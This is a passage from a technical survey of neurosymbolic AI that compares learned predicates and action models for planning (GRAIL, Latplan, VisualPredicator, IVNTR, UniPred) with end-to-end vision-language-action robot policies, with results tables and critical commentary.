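In the full games, the system with the highest return was not the one that completed the task most often. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's sketches had the highest return, 8,155, but it reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all six divers. GRAIL was the only system that did, 1.05 times per episode with GPT-4o's sketches.

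Both games give points for defeating enemies, so an agent can score well without pursuing the main goal. For Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues suggest that the expert functions suit the goal better. For Seaquest, they point to differences in "close to an enemy", a predicate that helps decide between the two policies. BlendRL's version was nearly constant, whereas GRAIL's formed a wide band around each enemy, which fits enemies that enter from the sides. It is puzzling how GRAIL could have learned this from rewards, because the first stage had no enemies and the second kept the valuation functions fixed. With only three training runs per system, chance may also explain some of the reversal.

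GRAIL learned clearly wrong meanings for some predicates even when its returns were reasonable. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of the ladder" was true of a ladder on a different floor. "On the ladder" favoured the top floor even for ladders further down, probably because reaching the top earns a large reward. These errors mostly occurred when the alignment was too weak.

Shindo and colleagues introduce the alignment loss with the example of an agent that swaps "left" and "right". But the rules already discourage a complete swap, because an agent that goes right when it is right of the ladder will not reach it. More likely, "left of the ladder" will come to mean "somewhere from which going right leads to reward". The misplaced concepts fit this description, and the useful diagonal region in Skiing does too, in a way. Such a predicate works well in the rule it was trained in, but could mislead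 an agent that uses it in a different rule.

### Objects from memory and objects from frames

GRAIL learned the meanings of its predicates, but a language model supplied the list of predicates and the rules. OCAtari supplied the objects, so the agent never had to find a ladder in the picture or recognise it in the next frame. It learned "left of" from nearly perfect coordinates, which a robot with a camera does not have.

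A test of BlendRL gives some idea of the effect of imperfect perception. When Shindo and colleagues hid each object from the trained agent with a probability of 10 to 50%, its scores fell substantially, partly because it relied on its logic policy when it had missed a nearby enemy. Training with hidden objects might have made the agent more robust.

*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) presents an agent that does take its atoms from the frames. The system is also called GRAIL, but it shares little with the other GRAIL beyond the name and the style of reasoning. It learns by imitating recorded human play instead of from rewards. A network turns each frame into a probability for every ground atom, such as close(player, enemy). OCAtari provides the labels for training this network, which then stays fixed while the agent learns the rule weights from the human player's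 actions. People wrote the predicates and the rules.

The recordings also include where the player was looking. A second network learns to predict this, and during training the system lowers the value of atoms about objects that the player would probably ignore. Suppose 20% of the predicted gaze falls on the player's character and 50% on an enemy. An atom about both gets the factor 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so a truth value of 0.9 becomes 0.54. The average scores were:

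| Game | Neural imitation | Rules without gaze | Rules with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 306 | 2,519 | 6,308 |
| Seaquest | 139 | 454 | 502 |
| Freeway | 29.7 | 24.6 | 30.0 |

The rules helped greatly in Asterix and Seaquest but not in Freeway, where all the methods scored about the same. Gaze made the largest difference in Asterix, though the scores there varied widely from game to game. The version with gaze, when trained on 10% of the recordings, beat the version without gaze trained on all of them.

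The GRAIL that learns by imitation predicts atoms from pixels, but it needs a label for every atom. Shindo and colleagues' GRAIL doesn't need these labels, though it does need the objects' coordinates. The imitation learner relies on OCAtari only to train its perception network, while Shindo and colleagues' system relies on it whenever it plays. INSIGHT, from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, goes further by refining its perception while it learns to play.

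The imitation learner was also tested with more objects than it had been trained on. In Seaquest, it was trained on frames with at most one or at most two objects of each type. It scored higher than the neural imitators in the test with two, but it also did considerably better after training with two than with one. A rule about all enemies should be learnable without a second enemy in the training data, so the weakness probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the perception network. That network has one output for each ground atom on a fixed list. If a game contains more sharks than the list allows for, the rules would apply to the extra sharks, but the network has no outputs for them.

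## Learning symbols and action models for planning

The game-playing agents' rules map the current situation to an action. A planning agent has rules that describe what each action does, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. People usually write these rules by hand, but several lines of research try to learn them, along with the predicates they use, from images or robot data.

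### One action and a search

In PDDL, lifting one block off another looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

Question marks indicate variables. The arm can unstack x from y if x is on y, x is clear and the gripper is empty. Afterwards y is clear, the arm holds x, and the three atoms after "not" are false. All other atoms keep their values. Researchers call this simple form of action STRIPS, after a planner from 1971.

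The arm has three more actions: stack(x, y), pick-up(x) for a block on the table, and put-down(x). With three blocks, the four actions have 18 instantiations. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is on(C, A). Breadth-first search looks at all states one action away, then at all states two actions away, and so on:

1. At the start, only unstack(A, B) has true preconditions.
2. The arm now holds A. It can put A on the table or back on B, but the second option leads back to the start, so the search drops it.
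3. With A on the table, the only action that leads to a new state is unstack(B, C).
4. B can go on the table or on A. The search follows both options.
5. If B is on the table, pick-up(C) and stack(C, A) reach the goal.

The plan has six actions. This world has only 22 states, but larger ones have too many to examine. Planners therefore use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal and direct the search to promising states.

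The description of unstack does not mention the goal. If someone asks for B on A instead, or adds a fourth block, the planner can find a plan with the same four actions, even if the agent has never built that tower. A policy trained by rewards to put C on A has only learned which actions help with that task. The planner's advantage depends on a correct model. If the model omits the precondition that a block must be clear before it is lifted, the planner will produce plans that lift covered blocks.

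### Compressing images into codes

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) describes Latplan, an early system that learned such a model from unlabeled images. The images came in pairs, and each pair showed a puzzle before and after one legal move. One network compressed each image into a string of bits, and another reconstructed the image from the bits. Latplan then treated every bit as a proposition and used the differences between paired strings to build a PDDL model for an ordinary planner. Asai and Fukunaga tested it on the 8-puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi and LightsOut.

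In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021), a longer version of the work, the system encodes an image of the start and one of the goal, runs the planner, and decodes the states along the plan into a series of pictures. The pictures are necessary because the learned actions are not connected to anything a robot can do. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) explains that a person or robot has to look at the pictures and move the tiles accordingly.

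Latplan's bits describe the image as a whole, without objects or variables, so a model learned on three blocks does not apply to a fourth. FOSAE, a first-order extension from 2019, learned predicates over objects, also by reconstructing its input. But a predicate that helps to reconstruct a picture may be useless for planning. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) also report in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* that FOSAE suits only actions without arguments. In their tests, it solved 35% of tasks with additional objects in one domain and at most 1.2% in five others. However, they trained it to imitate demonstrations, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it performs in its original use in planning.

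Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, connect the learned actions to a robot. Their system receives an image, the number of the skill that the robot carried out, and the next image. It works in three stages:

1. A network gives each image a discrete code, trained so that the code and the skill number predict the next code. Images with the same code become one node in a graph of states.
2. A constraint solver gives each node a list of true and false predicates, and each skill a list of preconditions and effects, so that the model reproduces the transitions in the graph.
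3. An image classifier learns to recognise these predicates in new pictures.

In the second stage, as in all learning from successful actions, the data contain no failures, so they can't rule out a model in which every skill is always possible. The solver therefore treats a skill as impossible in a state where the robot never used it, but allows exceptions with a penalty. Among models that fit about equally well, it selects those with fewer effects, then those with fewer preconditions.

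On real photographs of a dinner table with five objects, the system found a correct plan for every tested pair of start and goal images. The first stage had split 71 actual states into 111 nodes, and the second stage merged the duplicates. Searching the unmerged graph succeeded in 93.5% of cases. But the model is propositional, like Latplan's, so picking up the same cup from two places counts as two unrelated skills, and a new cup requires new training data.

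### Finding the simplest first-order model

One way to get variables is to search directly for a first-order model. *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2019) starts from a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. The nodes contain no information about what is in the state, and the edges are labelled only with types of action, such as "pick up". The task is to find objects, predicates and actions that would generate exactly this graph.

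Many models could produce the same state graph, including one that gives every state its own predicate. Bonet and Geffner therefore limit the number of predicates, actions, arguments and objects to small values. For each choice of these numbers, they write the conditions for producing the graph as a large propositional formula, and a SAT solver looks for truth values that satisfy it. In the blocks world, the Towers of Hanoi and two other domains, a single graph of a small problem was enough to learn a correct general model.

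The method needs the complete graph because it treats a missing edge as an impossible action. It also requires identifying when two observations show the same state, which is hard with camera images. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) write in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* that the SAT search does not scale. Their newer methods need only sequences of actions, without states.

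In the sequence unstack(A), put-down(), pick-up(A), stack(B), each action names only the block that the agent has to choose. The method tests possible predicates one at a time for consistency with the sequence. One candidate, p(x), becomes true when the arm unstacks or picks up x, and never becomes false. The third action would then make p(A) true when it is already true, which the method assumes cannot happen, so it rejects this version of p. The contradiction disappears if putting down or stacking makes p false for whichever block it was true of. This predicate is "holding", although the method is not given that name. From it, the method can infer that the arm was holding A when it carried out stack(B), and can then use this information to discover "on".

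Gösgens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the domain, suitable sequences are enough to learn a model that allows exactly the same sequences as the true one. The proof assumes that the names of the actions and blocks are recorded without error. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) learns from images that may show only part of the scene, but it also receives every action with its objects and a complete symbolic description of the final state.

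### Predicates written as programs

A robot needs predicates that help it plan, so some systems invent candidates and keep the ones that help. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar et al., 2024) uses a vision-language model to write each predicate as a short Python program. The program for holding(robot, block) first checks the gripper's fingers. If they are open, it returns "false". Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and queries a vision-language model about whether the robot is holding the block. Numbers drawn on the objects identify the block in the query.

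Other programs compute a predicate from existing ones. Clear(x) checks that no block is on x. The program for towers on a plate uses the same recursion as the rules for "above". It counts a block as on the plate if the block rests directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

The agent starts with almost empty action descriptions and improves them by trying to solve training tasks:

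1. It plans with its current model and carries out the plans. Many fail.
2. The vision-language model compares states where a skill worked with states where it failed, or images before and after an action, and proposes predicates that might explain the difference.
3. A search picks a small set of predicates that separates successes from failures. Once the agent has enough successful plans, the search also considers how efficiently the predicates let it plan.
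4. The agent learns new preconditions and effects, and tries again.

In one run on a coffee-making task, the agent's failed plans fell from 800 to zero after eight rounds, and it kept 9 of the 46 proposed predicates.

The learner should also prefer simple preconditions. If a robot learns to pour coffee with only one cup, the jug may have been in the machine before every successful pour. An older learning method would make this a precondition, so the robot would return the jug to the machine before filling each additional cup. Liang and colleagues instead choose the simplest condition that separates successes from failures. Without this change, success on a block-stacking task fell from 96% to 12%.

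They tested the system in simulation, on tasks with more objects than in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. "Object features only" is a version that could not query the vision-language model or define predicates from other predicates.

| Task | Training → test | VisualPredicator | Hand-written model | Object features only | No invented predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
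| Cover targets with blocks | 2 → 3 blocks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| Build towers | 3–4 → 5–6 blocks | 96 | 94 | 7 | 1 |
| Cover targets, some blocks too heavy | 2 → 3 blocks | 97 | 100 | 46 | 37 |
| Make coffee | 1 → 2–3 cups | 65 | 99 | 68 | 0 |
| Balance blocks to start a machine | 2 or 4 → 4 or 6 blocks | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25 |

Liang and colleagues call these results near-perfect, which is true of four tasks but not of the coffee task, where the version restricted to object features did slightly better than the full system. Planning was also slow on the towers. The usual heuristic did not work with predicates defined from other predicates, so the planner counted unmet goals instead and examined about 1.1 million states per task.

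Two related systems also use vision-language models. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the vision-language model evaluates visual predicates in the image, and a PDDL planner starts from the resulting atoms. *ExoPredicator* (2025) selects proposed predicates by how well they support planning, but simplifies perception to focus on learning the planning model.

### Predicates learned from their effects

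IVNTR, a system by Li and colleagues, trains a small network for each predicate without labels for ground atoms. It generates a candidate effect vector for the predicate, which lists whether each action makes the predicate true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0).

Suppose the system guesses that pick-up makes an unknown predicate p(x) true and put-down makes it false. For a recording of pick-up(A), the network should output 0 for p(A) before the action and 1 after it, and its output for every other block should not change. A network that detects held blocks can meet these constraints in all recordings, so its error becomes small.

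Suppose instead the guess is that both actions make p true. When the arm picks up A and then puts it down, p(A) should be true in the state between the two actions because pick-up has just made it true, but it should also be false because put-down has yet to make it true. No network can output both values, so the error stays high. IVNTR uses the errors to decide which vector to try next. With ten actions there are 3^10 = 59,049 vectors, but most predicates change with only a few actions, so the search starts with vectors that are mostly zeros. Finally, the system selects the predicates that work best for planning.

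Li and colleagues trained IVNTR on 500 or 2,000 demonstrations per domain. These are its success rates in simulation:

| Task | Training → test | As in training | More objects | Hand-written planner, more objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites taking readings | 2 → 3 satellites and targets | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Packing blocks into towers | 4–5 → 6–7 blocks | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Measuring people's temperature | 2–3 → 4 people | 90% | 88% | 100% |
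| The same, with climbing | 0–1 → 2 platforms | 92% | 66% | 82% |
| Climbing to fetch an object | 0–1 → 2 platforms | 79% | 53% | 82% |
| Engraving blocks so that they fit | 3–4 → 5–6 blocks | 98% | 79% | 100% |

A graph neural network that imitated the same demonstrations solved 24% of the larger block problems and at most 6% of the larger problems elsewhere. Li and colleagues then transferred the two climbing tasks to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. IVNTR scored 0.78 and 0.55 out of 1, close to the 0.83 and 0.59 of an expert-written planner. Most failures came from errors in perception and in the robot's estimate of its own position.

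In these domains, IVNTR took the position and shape of each object as input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, extended the approach to photographs with a system called UniPred. Its small networks work on features from DINOv3, a pre-trained image network. A language model proposes the effect vectors, which made learning three to four times faster in most of the domains compared. About 20 demonstrations were enough for each of two tabletop tasks.

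UniPred also handles preconditions with quantifiers. In one task, the robot may wipe the table only if no toy is on it:

∀x (toy(x) → ¬on(x, table))

Removing a toy from the table makes the statement "no toys are on the table" true only if it was the last toy there. No action therefore has a fixed effect on this statement, and IVNTR, which needs fixed effects, could not solve the task. UniPred lets actions change only the basic atoms, such as on(toy1, table), and recomputes the quantified statement after each step.

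On photographs of new arrangements, UniPred found a working plan for 92% of table-cleaning problems and 98% of problems that involved retrieving objects from clutter. When GPT-4o judged the atoms instead, the figures were 33% and 18%, even though it was given a correct set of predicates. This is good evidence for training the classifiers on the robot's own data, at least when the alternative is a model from 2024. Newer models perceive scenes much better and might narrow the difference.

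### Composing predicates from simpler ones

Vision-language models also evaluated some predicates incorrectly in VisualPredicator. The model could not reliably detect whether a jug was filled, so Liang and colleagues supplied that predicate themselves. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, argue that a system should define such complex concepts by rules over simpler predicates that a vision model can evaluate, rather than query the model about them in one step. The system should then use logic to compute how certain the conclusion is.

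Their own experiment concerns the rules. They used Popper, a program for inductive logic programming, to learn how to build towers from positive and negative examples. It learned three things in order, and could use each in learning the next:

1. Which material belongs at which level, for example stone at the bottom.
2. What a tower is, with one rule for a single block and another that moves up a level and applies the definition to the remaining blocks.
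3. Where towers may stand, relative to a given central position.

The training towers had two or three blocks. Because the definition of a tower is recursive, the learned rules also worked for four-block towers, with new blocks and in new places. Borys and Stepanova had to add the rule that wood belongs at the fourth level, since no example showed it. On average, learning all the rules correctly took 243 examples, or 77 when they picked the examples by hand.

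This experiment does not test the argument about vision, because it took place in a simulated grid with the true ground atoms given. Composition can also make judgements worse, because errors in the simpler atoms add up. With ten blocks, asking once whether a block is clear may be more reliable than asking whether each of the other nine rests on it. VisualPredicator already composes some of its predicates, including "clear". One of its failures involved predicates that are hard to break into simpler ones. The model could not reliably distinguish wooden blocks from metal ones, so Liang and colleagues had to mark the heavy blocks by colour. The model failed with black and white before it succeeded with red and green.

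### What people still supply

None of these systems learns everything from pixels. VisualPredicator, IVNTR and UniPred are given low-level skills, such as picking, placing or climbing. These skills are finished programs, except for UniPred's pushing and pulling, which are networks trained separately on demonstrations. All three systems are also given the types of object, such as "block" or "cup", and the predicates used to state the goals. IVNTR and UniPred also need the predicates whose values never change during a task, such as an object's colour. To find objects in photographs, UniPred relies on pre-trained detectors and a custom one for difficult objects. STRIPS-WM doesn't need to be given objects or predicates, but it lacks variables and is still given the skills. Bonet and Geffner's method learns objects, predicates and variables, but from a graph that someone has already extracted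 from the world.

The skills supplied to a robot determine which predicates are worth inventing. If the robot has no skill for turning a jug, it has no use for a predicate for whether the handle faces the gripper.

### Unreadable and wrong predicates

IVNTR's predicates have names like P2_1. In the climbing task, dropping an object into a container requires P2_1 and P2_2, and looking at the container or walking onto a platform can make one of them true. These predicates may have something to do with seeing or reaching the container, but the network does not define them. The planner works without definitions, and readable predicates are not always better for planning. When Li and colleagues replaced the effect vectors IVNTR had found with an expert's, success on the larger block problems fell from 82% to 63%.

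People need definitions to check a model before a robot uses it, or to correct it afterwards. The program for "clear" in VisualPredicator takes a minute to read and a programmer can fix it, whereas correcting P2_1 would require collecting more data and training it again. A predicate learned from its effects can also be a reasoning shortcut. If the gripper's light always came on when it held a block, a network could learn to detect the light instead of the block.

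During execution, a system that wrongly considers B covered may plan unnecessary moves or find no plan, while one that wrongly considers B clear reaches for a covered block. UniPred takes a new picture after every action and replans if the action failed, which helps with a slipped grasp. But replanning does not help if the classifier makes the same mistake in the new picture, because the planner then has no basis for changing its plan. On the real robot, UniPred scored 0.78 and 0.87 on the two tabletop tasks, while a person choosing among the same skills scored 0.87 and 0.95. Wang and colleagues attribute UniPred's remaining failures mainly to wrong atoms in situations unlike the training data.

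Ajith and Chamzas found a sharp limit of this kind in a simulation of their dinner table. As long as every object was in one of the known places, the classifier recognised the state almost perfectly, even when the camera had shifted, and the robot could recover from a failed grasp. But if the robot dropped a cup between two places, none of the 101 learned states described the scene, and the robot never recovered.

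A system can also catch some errors before it moves. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026), the system quickly generates a plan using learned symbolic rules, then checks it with a second learned model that predicts the objects' continuous movements. If the plan fails this check, the system searches with the second model instead. This method succeeded about as often as searching with the second model alone, with a fraction of the computation.

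## Direct robot policies compared with symbolic planners

Planning systems such as UniPred reason with predicates and use separate skills to move the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "place the red block on the green block", and directly outputs the robot's motion.

### From images to motion

One example is π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested a version that receives two small camera images, the position of the gripper and its fingers, and a command in English. A pre-trained vision-language model with two billion parameters processes the images and the command. A smaller network then outputs a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for a change in position, three for a rotation and one for the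 gripper. The robot carries out each chunk open-loop, without using new images until the chunk ends.

π0 learns by imitating recorded movements. Training takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture along with the images and the command, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To act, it starts with fresh noise and takes small steps in the direction it computes. Suppose one number in the chunk should be −2, for two centimetres down, and the noise starts it at 1. The direction is −3, so ten steps of −0.3 each take it from 1 to −2.

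This method, flow matching, is useful when several different movements would work. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average would drive the gripper into the cup, while flow matching usually produces a movement that passes on one side.

A VLA is end to end because a single training signal can adjust everything from image processing to movement. It has no explicit list of ground atoms and no explicit rule that a covered block must stay where it is. Its internal vectors may encode something similar, but people can't read it off or add an exception to it. According to *ZimaBlue* (2026), a paper on robot models that learn from video, end-to-end VLAs need less hand-built structure than modular systems but depend more heavily on recordings of robot actions to learn how space, time and physics work.

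Some robots use a network with a slow part and a fast part. In Figure's *Helix*, a VLA for humanoid robots, the slow part interprets the scene and the instruction and passes the fast part a vector, which contains no words or predicates. The fast part turns this vector into movements 200 times per second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that extends the fast part to the whole body, using input from cameras and touch sensors to control every joint.

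The lack of symbols can be an advantage when a robot handles objects with no fixed shape, such as towels. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* argues that explicit representations of such objects are unreliable. A predicate like folded(towel) would be little help to the robot in tracing the towel's edge with its thumb, pinching the corners, or putting back extra towels if it has picked up several, all of which it does.

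### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without pre-training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind and the count was 237 successes in 420 trials.

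According to a Chinese account of the test, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot got no credit for tidying a living room unless all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. If errors were independent, a robot would have to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time to put away all 14 toys in 56% of trials.

The robots had trained on the same three tasks in other places, so Figure's term "zero-shot" applies only to the homes and objects, which were new. Each task also had its own fixed version of the model, so the test does not show that one model can choose among the tasks.

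In first-order logic, the goal of tidying would be

∀x (toy(x) → in(x, basket))

A robot can do this without representing the rule, by picking up the next visible toy until it sees none. It still handles new toys in varying numbers, which is part of what the functional reading requires. The systems that learned predicates for planning have not shown comparable skill in unfamiliar homes. But the three chores do not require long chains of deduction, so they are weak evidence of reasoning. Salvador also sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework.

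Other companies are making similar models more capable and easier to use. In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a model that controls a robot's whole body (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). In November it released its most capable VLA so far, which Parada describes as more dexterous, reliable and safe (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Physical Intelligence has announced a service that lets companies train the latest models further on recordings from their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

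### The Towers of Hanoi

Duggan and colleagues compared VLAs with a planner on a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi. A robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the left area to the right one, using a middle area, without ever placing a larger block on a smaller one. With n blocks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four. They tested three systems:

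- The end-to-end VLA was π0, with further training on 300 recordings. Half of these showed complete three-block games, and the others started from random valid arrangements. Its only command was "Play Towers of Hanoi".
- The planner-guided VLA learned from the same recordings, but with a separate command for each pick or placement. During the test, it received these commands from a correct plan.
- The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 recordings of single stacking moves. A solver derived a PDDL model from labelled transitions between states, much as in Bonet and Geffner's method. A classical planner then chose the moves, a detector located the blocks, and small learned policies moved the arm.

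| | Neuro-symbolic system | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (new) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ |

Fine-tuning the end-to-end VLA used about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system, not counting the original training of π0.

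Most of the difference with three blocks seems to come from motor control. If each move succeeded 87% of the time, independently of the others, all seven moves would succeed 38% of the time, close to the measured 34%. For the planner-guided VLA, the same calculation gives 3%. The errors were not really independent, since most end-to-end games that got past the first four of the 14 picks and placements went on to finish. But Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to inaccurate movements. The VLA often retried a missed grasp and missed again.

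With four blocks, both VLAs began as if there were three. The smallest block must first go to the right area with three blocks, but to the middle with four. The planner-guided VLA moved it to the right despite the correct command, and the planner then computed a new sequence. Motor errors don't explain the failures with four blocks, because a success rate of 87% per move would still give 12% for a correct sequence of 15 moves.

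The puzzle strongly favours a planner. Its rules are short, every block is visible and has a distinctive colour, and the correct order changes completely when someone adds a block. Folding a towel is almost the opposite, because the sequence is simple and the movements are difficult. The neuro-symbolic system also received more symbolic help than the end-to-end VLA. People labelled the states in its recordings and indicated which transitions were possible, and the user supplied the start and goal of each game. Nobody wrote the PDDL rules by hand, but the system did not learn them from pixels alone. The VLA had to work out the rules from recordings of legal play.

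π0 also dates from 2024, and the way it was trained may have put it at a disadvantage. The standard training software converts absolute positions into relative movements, and Duggan and colleagues left this step on although their recordings already contained relative movements. They report that turning it off did not qualitatively change the results. The experiment is strong evidence that a planner helps when a new problem needs a new sequence, but weak evidence about the motor skills of the best VLAs in 2026.

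### Finding the facts, then searching

In household tasks, the agent usually has to find the objects before it can plan. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, built an agent for two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, where a typical task is to heat some food and put it on a table. Each action is a complete step, such as opening the fridge, so the agent does not control any joints. It works in two phases:

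1. A vision-language model explores the home through first-person images. It proposes facts such as inside(apple, fridge) and chooses where to look next. The harness, the software around the model, accepts a fact about an object's location only if several views or a successful interaction support it.
2. The model plans from these facts without seeing further images. A PDDL model, supplied in advance, determines which actions are possible, and a search compares different plans.

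In the second phase, the agent blocks impossible actions while the language model is generating them. Suppose the fridge is closed, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to putting the apple in the fridge, 0.3 to opening the fridge and 0.1 to walking to the table. The first action is impossible, so its probability becomes 0, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. Once the plan includes opening the fridge, putting the apple inside becomes possible. The agent applies this filter to each token, a small piece of text that forms part of an action's name.

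A possible action can still be useless, so the agent also searches ahead. At each point, it chooses the token with the highest score:

Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the plans found so far with this token, and p is the token's probability after filtering. N counts the visits to the current point, n counts how often the search has tried this token, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for tokens to which the language model gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. Plans that reach the goal get a fixed reward. Other plans score lower the longer they are and the greater their estimated distance from the goal.

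Albinhassan and colleagues compared this agent with direct policies, in which a vision-language model chooses one action after each new image. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The Qwen models have 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase agent, Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Two-phase agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Two-phase agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0 | 95.5 |
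| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct policy, Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Direct policy, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 50.8 |

The two-phase agent with the 4B model beat the direct 27B policy by 32.0 points in VirtualHome and 63.4 points in ALFWorld. Gemini 3 Flash did much better than the 27B model as a direct policy. In three more runs with extensive reasoning, it averaged 55.0% in ALFWorld and 87.2% in VirtualHome, where it was not significantly worse than the two-phase 4B agent. Direct policies thus improve greatly with better models, and models much stronger than Gemini 3 Flash now exist.

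Some of the advantage over the direct Qwen policies may come from help other than logic. These policies ran with reasoning switched off, and they lacked the part of the harness that keeps track of what the agent has inspected. A second experiment removes this problem by giving every version the same facts from the first phase and changing only how the 27B model plans:

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
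|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor search | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Filter only | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search only | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Filter and search | 99.0 | 95.5 |

In VirtualHome, either addition is enough. ALFWorld requires both, probably because its plans can have up to 30 actions, compared with 8 in VirtualHome. These results are good evidence that an explicit action model helps even when the facts are already known. The experiment does not include an ordinary PDDL planner, which could have used the same facts without a language model, so it does not show how much the language model contributes to the planning.

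Most of the remaining failures occurred before planning started. Across the three model sizes, the agent failed to collect the right facts in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, typically because it overlooked a small object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop. Only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had a usable description. The PDDL model's guarantee that a plan is possible holds only if the model is correct and the facts identify the right objects.

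People supplied that model, and the goal formulas came from the simulators' own annotations. The agent reacts to what it sees while exploring but then carries out the finished plan in an open loop. This works in a simulator where an opened fridge stays open. A real robot could drop the fork on the way to the dishwasher and continue with the plan. The direct policies received a new image after every action but often made poor use of it. In ALFWorld, the direct 27B policy had at least one failed action in 75% of tasks and completed 26% of those tasks.

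### A plan inside the policy

VLAs can also fail when the task stays the same and only the scene changes. LIBERO is a standard collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO-Plus varies these tasks by changing the camera, lighting, background, image noise, wording, layout or starting position of the arm. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, compared several VLAs with their own system, NS-VLA, which adds a symbolic plan. These are the average success rates from the first version of the paper, published in March 2026:

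| Model | LIBERO, all training recordings | LIBERO, one recording per task | LIBERO-Plus, all LIBERO recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 35.7% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 37.4% | 53.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 55.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.5% | 65.3% | 58.9% |
| NS-VLA | 98.6% | 69.1% | 79.4% |

Four of the five ordinary VLAs score above 94% on the original tasks, but they lose between 27 and 52 points when the scenes change. The instruction "Pick up the mug and put it on the plate" means the same in dim light, so the losses probably come mainly from perception and movement. NS-VLA also loses 19 points.

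NS-VLA divides an instruction into stages. For "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it", the stages are to pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer, and close the drawer. A pointer marks the current stage, and the VLA receives that stage as its instruction. If m(t) is the number of the stage at time t, then

m(t) = m(t − 1) or m(t − 1) + 1

In a revised version of the system, a gate checks a condition before the pointer advances. For example, the pointer leaves the first stage once the gripper holds the bowl.

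This plan tracker contains very little logic. It works like a checklist with conditions. It has no rules that apply to all objects, and it does not derive new facts or search for another plan. Its pointer also cannot move back, so if the bowl slips out of the gripper during the second stage, the plan does not return to "pick up the black bowl". The VLA has to recover under the instruction to place the bowl in the drawer.

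Zhu and colleagues tested each component of the revised system on LIBERO-Long, a set of multi-step tasks, after training on five recordings per task. The full system succeeded in 40.6% of trials. Without the gate, the most logical part of the tracker, it succeeded in 39.0%, only 1.6 points lower. Success fell to 28.2% without reinforcement learning at the end of training, and to 0% without separate instructions for each stage.

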